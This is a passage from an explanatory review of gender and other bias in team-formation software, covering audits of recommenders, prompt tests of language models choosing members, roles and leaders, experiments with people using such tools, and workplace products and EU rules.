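Learning from a biased record is enough to preserve a gap. The gap grows only if something gives extra weight to whoever is ahead, and here managers do this by usually choosing from the top of the list. Alternating men and women slows the growth because Ana moves up to second place, but Carla still gets no work. A random order would reduce the gap over time, but it would be a poor choice if the analysts differed in ability. A company could compromise by trying a less familiar person on some projects, which would also show how well that person does.

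People may also respond to the recommendations. *Designing Gender-Balanced Evaluation Committees with AI* (Conde-Ruiz, Díaz Salazar and Ganuza, 2026) models economists who favour candidates working on topics similar to their own. Successful candidates become the next evaluators. Men tend towards theory and women towards applied work, but nobody is prejudiced. Even a small imbalance grows, because people who expect a poor match are less likely to enter the profession. If the same number of theorists and applied economists always came forward, each committee would reproduce its own mix instead.

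The growth can be slow. By their formulas, if 85% of men and 15% of women choose theory, and entry costs are low enough that some women would enter under any committee, a committee that is 60% theorists will be at most about 61% theorists in the next round. An audit that followed only a few rounds could miss a loop like this.

### What these audits leave out

Most of these datasets do not record gender. Amendola and colleagues used a program that guesses gender from a user's name and country, and in their smaller sample it could classify only 3,728 of 9,560 people. They acknowledge that the program treats gender as binary and that some women pose as men online. Small error rates also matter when few users are women. If 9.3% of users are women and the program mislabels 2% of each gender, about one in six of the people it labels as women will be men. Errors like these usually make a real gap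 look smaller.

The audits' measure of accuracy is also weak. It counts the real past team as the correct answer, so, as with the retail chain's ratings, a program scores higher by copying any bias in the original decisions. The accuracy lost by making a program fairer is therefore partly just disagreement with past choices, and a program that loses no accuracy has not been shown to recommend teams that are as good or better. Testing that would require recording how the recommended teams perform.

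None of the audits measures who goes on to lead or whose opinions count, and a fair list of recommendations may not lead to fair influence. If women are 20% of the candidates, a program that achieves demographic parity in every team of five puts one woman in each. Karpowitz and colleagues found that women had less influence in such teams. Putting the same women together in fewer teams might give them more influence, but that arrangement would fail a check for demographic parity in each team.

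## Tests of language models that choose team members, roles and leaders

A neural team recommender learns from records of past teams, but a manager can ask a language model for a team by pasting in a few profiles, because the model has already learned from a vast amount of general text. Researchers test for bias by running their own prompt many times and comparing how the model treats different candidates. Most of these tests cover who joins a team and what work each person gets, and only a few cover who leads it.

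### Picking six developers from ten

Parziale and colleagues used their recruiter prompt to have GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku choose six developers out of ten and assign each a task. They ran each model ten times on each of 100 groups, for 3,000 decisions in all. Every group had two people each from the United States, Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and Nigeria.

The profiles were real, so the candidates differed in more than country and pronouns. The researchers therefore used a regression to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others fixed. The other features included biography length, years of experience and mentions of particular tools.

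The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. Suppose six out of ten candidates get a place, and an American who uses he/him has the average 60% chance. The odds are 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5. With an odds ratio of 0.79, a similar candidate who uses she/her has odds of 1.5 × 0.79 = 1.185, which is a 54% chance (1.185 ÷ 2.185). With an odds ratio of 0.03, a similar candidate who uses they/them has a chance of about 4%.

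The table compares pronouns with he/him and countries with the United States. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Candidate | GPT | DeepSeek | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses they/them | 0.03* | 0.17* | 0.03* |
| Uses she/her | 0.79* | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| From Nigeria | 1.46* | 1.54* | 1.39* |
| From Brazil | 1.02 | 1.54* | 1.43* |
| From India | 1.06 | 1.52* | 1.05 |

Candidates who used they/them had far lower odds of getting a place with all three models. Those who used she/her had lower odds only with GPT. Nigerians had higher odds than Americans with all three models, but the paper's introduction contradicts its tables by listing Nigerians among the candidates who were less likely to get a place.

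Some of the other effects were also strange. Naming a communication platform in the biography multiplied a candidate's odds by 1.7 to 4.4, while each extra year of experience lowered them by 3% to 5%. By the GPT estimate, ten extra years would cut the odds by about a third, a larger drop than from using she/her.

### How much of this is bias

The regression treats ten runs on the same group as if they involved ten different sets of people, but repeated runs add little information when a model gives nearly the same answer each time. In the worst case, where all ten runs are identical, the margins of error should be about three times as wide (√10 ≈ 3.2). The result for they/them would still be significant with every model, but GPT's penalty for she/her would not be, and neither would any model's preference for Nigerians.

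Some of the pronoun groups were probably very small. For people who used "any/all" pronouns, Claude's odds ratio was 72,306, and its confidence interval had no upper limit. Estimates become this extreme when a model picks every member of a small group every time. If few people used they/them, a few unusual biographies could also explain part of the they/them result.

An earlier experiment that changed only the location on each profile showed that biographies can also mislead in larger groups. In *Nigerian Software Engineer or American Data Scientist?*, Nakano, Shimari and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 eight GitHub profiles at a time, two each from the United States, India, Nigeria and Poland, and asked for a team of six. If country and biography made no difference, 75% of the candidates from each country would get a place. The researchers then repeated the test with every possible reassignment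 of the locations. The table shows their results, converted to the share of candidates who got a place.

| Where the person was from | With the true location | With a US location |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 65% | 65% |
| India | 75% | 78% |
| Nigeria | 81% | 87% |
| Poland | 81% | 84% |

Listing a US location improved non-Americans' chances with GPT-4, and Americans did slightly worse when their profiles gave another country. Americans still did worst overall, so something else in their biographies must have counted against them by more than the location helped. A simple comparison of countries suggests that GPT-4 was biased against Americans because it doesn't separate these two effects.

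The Nigerian advantage that Parziale and colleagues found may also come from differences in the biographies, because a regression can adjust only for the features that researchers measured. Swapping the pronouns on the same profiles would be a much better test of their result for they/them pronouns.

### Who gets to organise

Parziale and colleagues' list of 56 tasks did not include "team leader". The closest were the organisational tasks, which involve managing a project. The researchers compared each kind of task with coding, which the models assigned most often. A ratio of 0.5 means that, for every coding task, a group received half as many tasks of that kind as the comparison group did.

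| Organisational tasks | GPT | DeepSeek | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses she/her | 0.66* | 0.19* | 0.24* |
| From Nigeria | 0.45* | 1.16 | 0.46* |
| From Brazil | 2.93* | 3.74* | 2.76* |
| From India | 1.89* | 2.09* | 3.17* |
| From the UK | 2.09* | 1.70 | 3.40* |

If each model gave candidates who use he/him 20 organisational tasks for every 100 coding tasks, these ratios imply that similar candidates who use she/her would get about 13 from GPT, 4 from DeepSeek and 5 from Claude. DeepSeek and Claude were no less likely to select candidates who use she/her for the team, but were much less likely to give them organisational rather than coding tasks. An audit of selection alone would have missed this difference in task assignment.

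Candidates with she/her pronouns probably got more coding and less planning than candidates with he/him pronouns, judging by the ratios that Parziale and colleagues report. Relative to coding, she/her candidates got fewer clerical tasks than he/him candidates from DeepSeek (ratio 0.14) and Claude (0.07), and fewer supportive tasks from DeepSeek (0.16). Almost every other significant ratio for she/her was also below 1. Parziale and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models gave women supportive and communicative work and men technical work.

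That could still affect who leads, because someone who plans the work has a reason to address the whole team, and so has more chances to claim leadership and have others grant it. However, the analysis estimated roughly a thousand ratios, so about fifty would look significant by chance. The low ratio for she/her is more believable than most because it appears with all three models.

*She Elicits Requirements and He Tests* (Treude and Hata, 2023) found a strong male default in a translation program. Treude and Hata used it to translate sentences such as "As a software engineer, she tests" into Finnish, which has one word for "he" and "she", and back into English. Across 100 rounds with 56 tasks, "she" became "he" in 80% of the sentences. The share was 100% for testing, 98% for planning and 6% for eliciting requirements (finding out what users need), but the other 94 translations about requirements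 said "he/she" or "he or she". Parziale and colleagues cite the study as earlier evidence that models link supportive tasks with women, but it doesn't show a link between women and any kind of work, because only four of the 5,600 translations kept "she".

### The same skills under a different name

Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, tested newer models with invented students so that they could hold everything except the name constant. They chose 140 names common in seven countries, half men's and half women's. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 then divided classes of 28 students among four software teams.

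When the models had only the names, they tended to assign men to core development and women to interface design. This bias was strongest in GPT-5.2, the most recent of the OpenAI models. A man's odds of getting interface design instead of core development were 0.12 times a woman's with GPT-4.1, 0.05 times with DeepSeek and less than 0.01 times with GPT-5.2.

The researchers then added each student's year of study. All three models tended to assign final-year students to core development and first-years to interface design, as if interface design were the easier job. Men were still more likely than women to get core development.

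In the last version, each student had a list of skills that suited two of the four teams. The researchers moved names between lists so that the same skills appeared under different names. The models chose one of the two suitable teams 99.2% of the time, but the name still affected which one. If each model assigned half of the women who suited both core development and interface design to core development, the reported odds ratios imply that GPT-4.1 would assign 72% of the men with the same skills there, GPT-5.2 74% and DeepSeek 59%.

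No single assignment looks wrong, because the student is qualified for either team. To have an 80% chance of detecting the GPT-5.2 gap, an instructor would need about 60 men and 60 women who suited both teams, so a class of 28 is far too small.

### Hiring tests point the other way

Hiring tests usually show little bias against women in newer models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, and the models answered yes or no to whether each should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, answered yes for White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than for Black-sounding ones, and for men 1.9 points more often than for women.

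None of the later models significantly favoured White or male names. Most slightly favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and female names, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their older generation consists of a single model. In a Japanese test, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), scores also favoured women, significantly so for four of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

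These hiring results are compatible with those for team roles. A model can slightly favor women when choosing whom to interview and still assign them to interface design. Hiring tests also evaluate people one at a time for a job, while a team has a limited number of places and roles, so giving one person a role denies it to another.

The direction of racial bias also depends on the test. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), every model favoured names associated with women, as in the hiring tests, but also stereotypically White names. The trials were contrived, as the paper acknowledges, but the result suggests that hiring tests may not reliably predict how a model will choose a team.

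*Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions* (2024) reports the most direct test of how language models choose a leader, and one of the oldest. GPT-4 received only the names and genders of invented people at a school and had to make one of them responsible for leadership. It chose a man every time. When other models chose a woman, they cited her organisational and coordination skills, although the prompt contained no information about anyone's skills.

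Asking a model for its opinion of women leaders would probably not reveal that it gives women fewer organising tasks. *BiasLab* (2026) presented models with claims that men or women make better leaders, and the models rejected claims favouring men more strongly than they endorsed claims favouring women. A company that asked this kind of question could therefore be wrongly reassured.

A model that makes fair choices may still be biased. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a pattern in the internal activity of several open-weight models that tracks how expert a user seems to be. Changing this pattern altered the models' answers in a question-answering task and a hiring task. Gender, race and socioeconomic status affected the pattern even where the models' answers showed no gap. A model that passes a test with one prompt may therefore fail with another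 that relies more on its estimate of competence.

### Language models in the leader election

Qian and colleagues also ran their Lost at Sea election with language models. In this election, groups of four choose a leader for a survival quiz. Each group consisted of four copies of the same model, which did not talk to one another. Each copy played one of the human participants and received that person's age, sex, ethnicity and survey answers, along with the transcript of the human group's discussion. It then rated its willingness to lead, ranked the others and took the leader's quiz.

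As in the human experiment, some groups saw names and pronouns and others saw only aliases. Agents in the alias groups knew their own gender but not the others'. In a third version, the agents read the alias transcripts but had no personal details to act out.

The table shows how often each kind of group elected a man. It also shows the leader gap, which is how far the elected leader's quiz score fell below the highest score in the group.

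| Group | Men elected, names visible | Men elected, aliases | Men elected, aliases and no personal details | Leader gap, names visible | Leader gap, aliases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 55% | n/a | 14.5% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 58% | 59% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 59% | 54% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57% | 73% | 52% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 58% | 55% | 51% | 12.5% | 11.0% |

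Gemini came closest to the human results. With names visible, it chose the same leader as the real group 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and it divided its errors between self-exclusion and peer-exclusion in a similar way. Qian and colleagues call this mirroring, but 46% agreement is a loose match.

Claude rarely agreed with the human groups when names were visible, but its leader gap was only 2.0%. Qian and colleagues conclude that Claude masked human bias and chose on merit. The gap, however, compares Claude's agents with one another, not the people they played. The four agents in each group were copies of the same model, and their scores on the five questions hardly varied. In 82 of the 88 groups with visible names, at least one man and one other member tied for the best score.

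Claude did better than chance, but its task was easier than the human voters'. By a rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads, electing a Claude agent at random would leave a gap of only 4% to 7%, compared with about 20% for people. The result doesn't show that Claude would choose a better leader from four real people.

### Why aliases did not help every model

Claude elected men in 50 of 88 groups when names were visible and in 72 of 99 when aliases hid them. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That meets the usual 5% significance threshold but not the 1% threshold that Qian and colleagues set. GPT also elected more men with aliases, while Gemini and Gemma elected slightly fewer, but chance could easily explain the changes in those three models.

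Qian and colleagues suggest that names and pronouns prompt Claude to correct for bias, perhaps because of its training, and that without them it stops correcting and tends to choose people who sound like male leaders.

The groups without personal details are evidence against the second half of this explanation. Claude's agents read the same anonymous discussions, and when a man ran against someone else, he won 47 of 94 times. If men's way of writing had been enough to win Claude's votes, men should have won more than half of these contests too.

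The personal details seem to account for the difference. With aliases, Claude's agents playing men rated their willingness to lead 1.33 points higher than its other agents did. The gap was 0.82 with names visible and vanished without personal details. Because of the gap with aliases, both candidates were men in 25 of the 99 alias groups, and neither was a man in two. Men also won 47 of the other 72 elections, each between a man and someone else. If those 72 had split evenly, men would have won 62% of all the alias elections, so roughly half of their excess wins arose before anyone voted.

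The gap between men and women in willingness to lead was wider with aliases than with visible names in all four models, whereas among people it narrowed with aliases, from 1.20 points to 0.82. An alias hides a person's identity from voters, and human groups seem to have favoured men in the voting. But an agent with an alias still had its own sex in its instructions and was told to behave like the person it was playing. This does not explain why the gap grew, or why Claude's voters favoured men more when the agents had personal details.

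A tool that picks a leader would not normally play a participant, so the version without personal details is the closest to real use. In that version, men won between 51% and 59% of elections, and no model's share was clearly above half. Removing names from a transcript may therefore work for such a tool, even though aliases did not help Claude. But it would not necessarily produce better leaders, because the leader gap was larger without personal details than with them in all four models.

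### What these prompts cannot show about use at work

None of the chosen teams did any work, so these tests cannot show whether a model's unusual choice of team was a mistake or was based on something useful. They can show unequal treatment of equal candidates only if the researchers keep everything except the label the same, as Entezami and colleagues did with their lists of skills.

Nakano and colleagues also gave the models very little information about the candidates, only biographies of about a dozen words. A manager could add work samples or past projects, which would probably reduce the bias, as listing skills did for the students. But a manager might instead add ratings of potential like the retail chain's, which were too low for women. The prompts also required an immediate answer in a fixed format, so the models could not ask for more information or say that two people were equally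 suitable.

A small bias may matter more at work than in a test. Managers have different habits, so someone whom one manager overlooks may do well with another. If a whole company uses the same model and prompt, the same people can lose out on every team.

The results also go out of date quickly. The newest model Gao and colleagues tested came out in April 2026, and developers have since released more capable ones. The models in Parziale and colleagues' study and in the leader election all date from 2024 or 2025, and most were small, so the exact figures are a poor guide to a tool a company might buy now.

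A company can, however, run this kind of test on its own model and prompt by changing only the names or pronouns on a set of profiles and comparing who gets a place and who gets which role. This need not be expensive, since Parziale and colleagues paid about $30 for 3,000 decisions and Nakano and colleagues paid $6.20 for 2,400.

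## Experiments with people using team-formation tools

Audits and prompt tests cover only the list or team that the software produces. People then choose how to act on that output, and their choices can weaken any bias in the software, reproduce it or add their own. Experiments can measure this by giving people different versions of the same tool. Most of these experiments record who receives an invitation or a message, which happens well before anyone emerges as a leader.

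### Four ways to form a team

In an experiment published in October 2026, Gomez-Zara and colleagues compared four methods using data from July to November 2021. Of the 386 students, university staff and local residents who took part, 332 worked in 83 teams of four. Each team had 30 minutes on a video call to design recruitment material for a fictional organisation that needed volunteers to drive cancer patients to hospital.

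Some sessions used random teams. In others, an algorithm assigned people to maximise variety in background and skills. In the rest, people had ten minutes to search a ranked list, send invitations and accept or decline them. Half of these designs ranked candidates only by how well they fitted the search, while the other half re-ranked them to favour people who would add variety to the searcher's team.

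The fit score, S, is the weighted sum described earlier. The re-ranked list used

S × H

where H measures how varied the searcher's team would be if the candidate joined. For categories such as gender and race, variety is 1 − Σp², where p is each category's share of the team. For numbers such as age and self-rated skill, it is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The program rescales these values and adds them up with equal weight.

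Suppose Ben and David want a third member, and only gender and design skill count. Ben rates his design skill 2 out of 5 and David rates his 4. Farid rates himself 5 and Carla rates herself 3. Leaving out the rescaling, the scores are

| | Farid | Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Fit score | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| Variety in gender | 0 | 0.44 |
| Variety in design skill | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| H (sum of the two) | 0.34 | 0.72 |
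| Fit score × H | 0.88 | 1.58 |

Farid ranks first by fit. Re-ranking puts Carla first, even though Farid would add more variety in skill. The real H has about ten components, so gender alone would rarely change anyone's rank this much.

Multiplying fit scores by H can also cause a problem when users give a criterion a negative weight. A candidate's fit score can then fall below zero, in which case a higher H moves that candidate down the list. To avoid this, a designer would need to rescale the fit scores before multiplying.

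### Whom people invited

People were much more likely to invite candidates with high fit scores. Gomez-Zara and colleagues take this as evidence that rank drives choice, but a high score also means that the candidate has what the user asked for. Users might have picked the same people from a shuffled list. Comparing choices from ranked and shuffled lists is a better test of whether order matters.

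With free choice, people were significantly less likely to invite someone of another gender, but showed no such preference by race. Re-ranking raised the average number of people of another gender in the first five places from 1.85 to 2.53. With re-ranking, users invited 9.75% of the people of another gender they were shown, up from 5.8%, and 10.8% of the people of another race, up from 6.9%. Invitation rates for people of the user's own gender or race stayed about the same.

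### From invitations to teams

The extra invitations had little visible effect on the teams. In the table, variety in background combines gender, age, race, ethnicity and nationality. The creativity figures are differences from random teams on a five-point scale.

| How teams formed | Teams | Variety in background | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 1.87 | 0 |
| Assigned for variety | 19 | 2.13 | −0.16 |
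| Free choice | 25 | 1.51 | −0.24 |
| Re-ranked choice | 19 | 1.63 | +0.21 |

Re-ranked teams were not significantly more varied than freely chosen ones. On average, they were only a third of the way from freely chosen teams to randomly assigned ones. A real effect is still possible, because with so few teams the experiment would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.85 standard deviations, and the observed difference was about 0.2. Any effect may also have weakened as teams formed, because people can decline invitations and small groups can merge.

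Another 42 people worked alone, and the analysis leaves them out. Some sessions did not divide evenly into groups of four, but in the sessions with choice a person could also end up alone because no group took them. Knowing who worked alone would help show whether re-ranking protects people whom others overlook.

### Conversation and creativity

Members of the teams that the algorithm assigned for variety reported talking with fewer teammates. Out of a possible three nominations as a frequent contact, they received about half a nomination fewer than members of random or freely chosen teams. One member of an algorithm-assigned team wanted to share ideas but "felt like they would not have listened to me".

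Gomez-Zara and colleagues suggest that people hold back when someone else imposes a varied team on them. But the random teams were also imposed and nearly as varied, and their members talked at least as much as those who had chosen one another.

Ten marketing and communication students, who did not know how the teams had formed, rated the originality and uniqueness of each team's work. Re-ranked teams scored 0.45 points higher than freely chosen ones, the only significant difference between any two methods. The researchers had predicted that re-ranked teams would beat all the others, but they did not score significantly higher than randomly assigned teams. The cause of the advantage over free choice is also unclear, because re-ranked teams were not measurably more varied.

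The small number of sessions weakens all these comparisons. Each session had 30 to 50 people and used a single method, so the 386 participants made up only 8 to 13 sessions, or two or three per method. The analysis treats the teams as independent, but people in the same session chose from the same pool and shared any technical trouble, so one unusual session could account for a difference in conversation or creativity.

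Nobody measured who led, and participants named the people they talked with, not the people who influenced them. The researchers did transcribe the calls and identify the speakers, so someone could still count speaking time. This matters because re-ranking could give Carla a place on a team with three men without giving her much say in it, as in the mostly male student teams that Karpowitz and colleagues studied.

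### Showing users how varied their team is

A tool can show users a diversity score and let them decide how to respond, instead of changing the order. *The Impact of Displaying Diversity Information on the Formation of Self-assembling Teams* (2020) examined how people react to this. According to Gomez-Zara and colleagues, scores and badges can backfire by strengthening people's attachment to others like themselves, possibly because labels make people think about who belongs to which group.

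*The Impact of Digital Nudging Techniques* (Vinella, Mosch and colleagues, 2022) reports a more encouraging result from 120 online workers on an innovation project. Users made more diverse choices when they saw their team's current diversity score and recommendations for improving it, but priming them with examples that contradict stereotypes backfired.

The two studies differ in their users and displays, so they do not establish when a label helps. Vinella and colleagues studied an unusually diverse crowd and gave personalised advice, which may be easier to act on than a badge.

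### Re-ranking on LinkedIn

The largest test of re-ranking took place on LinkedIn Recruiter, which employers use to find candidates. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe a three-week experiment in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of users. A random half saw the usual ranking, which was designed to predict successful hires. The other half saw a list re-ranked by a greedy method to match the gender balance of everyone who met the search criteria.

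If 40% of the matching candidates are women, the list must include at least one woman in the first three places, two in the first five and four in the first ten. A search counts as representative only if its list meets such minimums for both women and men at every place. Re-ranking raised the share of representative searches from 33% to 95%. Even a list in random order would often fail this test, so the original ranking was not necessarily biased in the two thirds of searches that failed.

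A second measure is based on the first 100 results and whichever gender is further below its target there. By the paper's definition, that gender had on average about 77% of its target share before re-ranking and 99% afterwards.

The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly, and LinkedIn extended the method to all Recruiter users. In the film data, by contrast, greedy re-ranking had left a team recommender no more accurate than chance. One likely reason for the difference is that everyone on a LinkedIn list already matches the search, so moving one candidate above another does little harm to the results.

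The message counts are totals, so they do not show whether more women received messages. The totals would look the same if recruiters had scrolled further to reach the same men as before. The target also depends on the search, so a recruiter who looks for people with "project leader" in their job title gets a list that reflects the gender balance of past project leaders, including any bias in how they got the title.

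### Recruiters working with an algorithm

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied what recruiters did with recommendations at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, a program suggests 100 people from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can review the suggestions and then search for more candidates, or go straight to their own search. The search results hide names, photographs and gender.

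The data cover 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men whom they contacted, so a ratio of 1 means recruiters contacted women and men at equal rates.

| Candidates | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|
| The program's top suggestions | 0.699 |
| Contacts by recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.813 |
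| Contacts by recruiters who reviewed the suggestions | 0.854 |
| Of these, people from the suggested list | 0.791 |
| Of these, people from later searches | 0.876 |

They conclude that recruiter and program together produce the fairest lists. But recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to review the suggestions, often based on its industry and how hard it seemed to fill. The vacancies in the two groups may therefore have differed from the start.

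The program's own figures suggest that they did. Its top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710 for the vacancies that recruiters reviewed, which were 63% of the total. If x is the ratio for the vacancies they skipped, then

0.699 ≈ 0.63 × 0.710 + 0.37 × x

which gives x ≈ 0.68. For the full list of 100 suggestions, the same calculation gives 0.66 for reviewed vacancies and 0.61 for skipped ones. These are rough figures, because the published ratios are monthly averages. Still, they imply a gap of 0.03 to 0.05 before any recruiter did anything, and the gap between the two groups of recruiters was 0.04. The kind of vacancy could explain most or all of the benefit that Kaya and Bogers attribute to combining the two.

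Comparisons within the same vacancies are more convincing. The people recruiters contacted from the program's list had a ratio of 0.791, compared with 0.710 for its top suggestions. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps without realising it. Gender was hidden in the results, so they may instead have noticed suitable women whom the program had ranked too low.

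The main figures measure demographic parity, which ignores qualifications, so a ratio below 1 is not always a sign of bias. The researchers therefore also compared people within 87 job categories. Women were overrepresented in only 13, including executive management and board positions, the category closest to leadership, where the ratio was 1.39. Balanced lists did not seem to discourage candidates, as the gender ratio had almost no relationship with the share of people who replied positively.

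Other evidence suggests that people often follow a biased program's recommendations. *BiasLab* cites an experiment in which people who received racially biased AI recommendations chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, whereas people without AI chose candidates from each group equally often. Kaya and Bogers also cite an experiment in which giving decision-makers gender-balanced lists reduced bias in some professions, but not in those where people had strong preferences.

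Jobindex's recruiters could correct the program more than most users of a shortlist can, and much more than a manager who picks one person from five names. They contacted about 23 people per vacancy and could look for others themselves.

### A robot that favours one teammate

Software could also influence who leads after a team has formed. In *Raising Stars*, Carsenti, Manor and colleagues (2025) tested this with a robot dog and 40 same-gender pairs of strangers. Each pair shared one task sheet and had to decode a sentence by finding symbols on cubes scattered around an outdoor area.

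Before the task, the robot walked up and nodded. For half of the pairs, it greeted both people and stood between them. For the other half, it greeted one person, chosen at random, and stood beside that person. A hidden researcher controlled the robot.

When the robot favoured one person, that person picked up the task sheet in 15 of 20 pairs and managed it for about twice as long as their partner. Favoured people rated their own leadership 4.6 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.9 for their partners. In interviews, 11 of the 20 partners said the other person had led. When the robot greeted both people, the two members of each pair gave similar ratings, and many said they had shared the lead.

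These results are suggestive but not strong. There were only 20 pairs in each condition, and several of the main tests only just reached significance. The favoured person also stood between the robot and their partner, so being in the middle may have mattered as well as being liked. Carsenti and colleagues reply that if position mattered, the robot would have seemed like the leader when it stood between the two people. This isn't convincing, because people may not think of a robot dog as a possible leader wherever it stands.

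If the effect is real, it resembles what Karpowitz and colleagues found when they appointed leaders by lot. An arbitrary signal at the start gave someone more responsibility, which shaped the rest of the task. A robot or meeting assistant that paid attention to overlooked members might therefore help them gain influence, while one that favoured whoever its records identified as a leader would reinforce the existing hierarchy. Since both members of each pair were the same gender, the experiment cannot show whether such a signal would overcome gender bias.

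Half of the people whom the robot passed over also described the teamwork negatively, compared with 4 of the 20 it favoured and one of the 38 who discussed teamwork after it had greeted both people. Carsenti and colleagues cite gentler designs, including a robotic microphone that made conversations in groups of three more balanced by turning towards quieter people.

### Whether a tool may steer people without telling them

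Gomez-Zara and colleagues' participants did not know that the program was re-ranking candidates to add variety, a goal they had not set, and they experienced their choices as their own. People who do not know about such a goal cannot object to it or notice if the re-ranking goes wrong. An employer with other aims could use the same technique to keep groups apart. The candidates have not agreed to the re-ranking either, whether the program moves them down for adding too little variety or keeps recommending them because of their race.

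The usual reply is that every ranking steers people, because someone has to be first. Even alphabetical order favours people whose names begin with A. Vinella and colleagues found that the order in which teammates appeared helped predict whom people selected. Turning re-ranking off would therefore leave users influenced by the original order, which may come from biased ratings or past choices.

This is a good argument against treating the original list as neutral, but it does not justify secrecy. Users who set their own weights know at least roughly why Farid comes first. If the program then multiplies Farid's score by another factor, the ranking no longer depends only on the weights they chose, and they have no way of knowing.

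A better argument for secrecy is that re-ranking might stop working if users are told about it. Gomez-Zara and colleagues raise this possibility and cite research suggesting that openness can make algorithmic influence more legitimate but less effective. But the evidence on diversity displays is mixed, and telling users that the program has balanced a list differs from showing them a score or badge. None of these experiments compared hidden re-ranking with the same re-ranking when disclosed.

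A tool could state its rule above the results and let users switch it off. LinkedIn's rule would fit in one sentence, and Geyik and colleagues chose it partly because it is easy to explain. Some users would switch it off, perhaps including those whose choices are most biased. An organisation could measure the effect by showing the notice to a random half of users and comparing whom each half invites.

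*TeamUp* (Gulwani, Suleiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for university courses that tells students why it recommends a project and lets them browse partners with complementary skills. The evaluation was a virtual experiment on 250 student profiles, so it does not show how real students respond to the explanations.

Users can also help to set the criteria. In *LIFT* (2020), an experiment with 289 participants, students proposed, voted on and weighted the criteria that an algorithm used to form their teams. They suggested some criteria that existing tools lacked, such as how organised people are. This process gives people an informed say before the program ranks or assigns anyone, but it does not guarantee a fair result, because a majority can vote against a criterion that would have helped a minority.

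## Tools in workplace use and the rules that cover them

LinkedIn Recruiter and Jobindex help companies find people to hire. Other software analyzes a company's current employees, using years of ratings, emails and meetings. European Union law sets strict requirements for much of this software because it can affect careers, but they do not apply until 2 December 2027.

Internal talent marketplaces match employees to projects, usually by comparing their skills and past roles with the project's needs. Some meeting software, such as Read AI's, measures how long each person speaks. Network analysis uses email and calendar records to find people who seem influential. Staffing assistants, some built on language models, suggest names in response to a written request.

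Some of the published checks on these products come from the companies that sell them. LinkedIn, for example, tested its own re-ranked lists. An outside auditor might have chosen a different measure of success.

### A score for influence

Microsoft's Viva Insights analyses how a company's staff use Microsoft's email, calendar and chat programs. Microsoft defines its "influence score" as a measure of how well connected someone is within the company, based on how often they email, meet, call and chat with colleagues. It also gives each person an influence rank, which reflects how well connected they are to other well-connected people, with 1 as the highest rank. Microsoft interprets a higher score as a sign that someone has more potential to drive change.

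The definition does not include a formula, but a standard way to make this kind of calculation is eigenvector centrality:

score = (sum of the contacts' scores) ÷ λ

where λ is a constant, the same for everyone, that makes all the scores fit together. Suppose six people work in an office where Ben leads the main project. If Ben's score is 1, λ is 2.23 and the other scores are as follows.

| Person | Regular contacts | Score |
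|---|---|---|
| Ben | David, Farid, Ivan | 1.00 |
| David | Ben, Farid | 0.81 |
| Farid | Ben, David | 0.81 |
| Ivan | Ben, Ana | 0.60 |
| Ana | Ivan, Ema | 0.34 |
| Ema | Ana | 0.15 |

David and Ana have two contacts each, but David's score is 2.4 times Ana's because one of his contacts is Ben. If project leaders mostly work with people like themselves (homophily), this kind of score rates people as more influential for resembling the leaders.

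Viva Insights also counts "diverse ties", contacts who have few links to a person's other contacts, and this measure would favour Ana. She has two, since Ivan and Ema do not work together, and David has none. Microsoft describes such ties as good sources of new information. An employer looking for a project leader could therefore prefer either Ana or David, depending on which measure it used.

The influence score measures neither perceived nor actual influence, because the records contain no opinions about colleagues and no decisions. People who work part-time or talk to colleagues face to face will also leave fewer records. The meeting figures should be read with caution too, because Microsoft's count of meeting hours includes meetings in a person's Outlook calendar that they never joined on Teams.

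Microsoft's *Advanced insights FAQ* describes Viva Insights as a way to analyse collaboration, not a tool for human-resource planning, and states that analysts work with aggregated and de-identified figures. In the network graphs that Microsoft's *Insights* describes, each dot is an unnamed employee, so a manager could not use them to choose between two particular employees unless the company were small enough for people to recognise the dots. But an employer could calculate similar network scores from its own email logs and keep the names. Before using these scores to choose anyone, the employer should at least compare the scores of men and women who do similar jobs and have the same number of contacts.

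### What the AI Act treats as high-risk

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including several in employment. One entry covers tools for recruiting and selecting people. Another covers tools that make decisions about promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate workers. Forming a project team from existing staff will usually come under task allocation.

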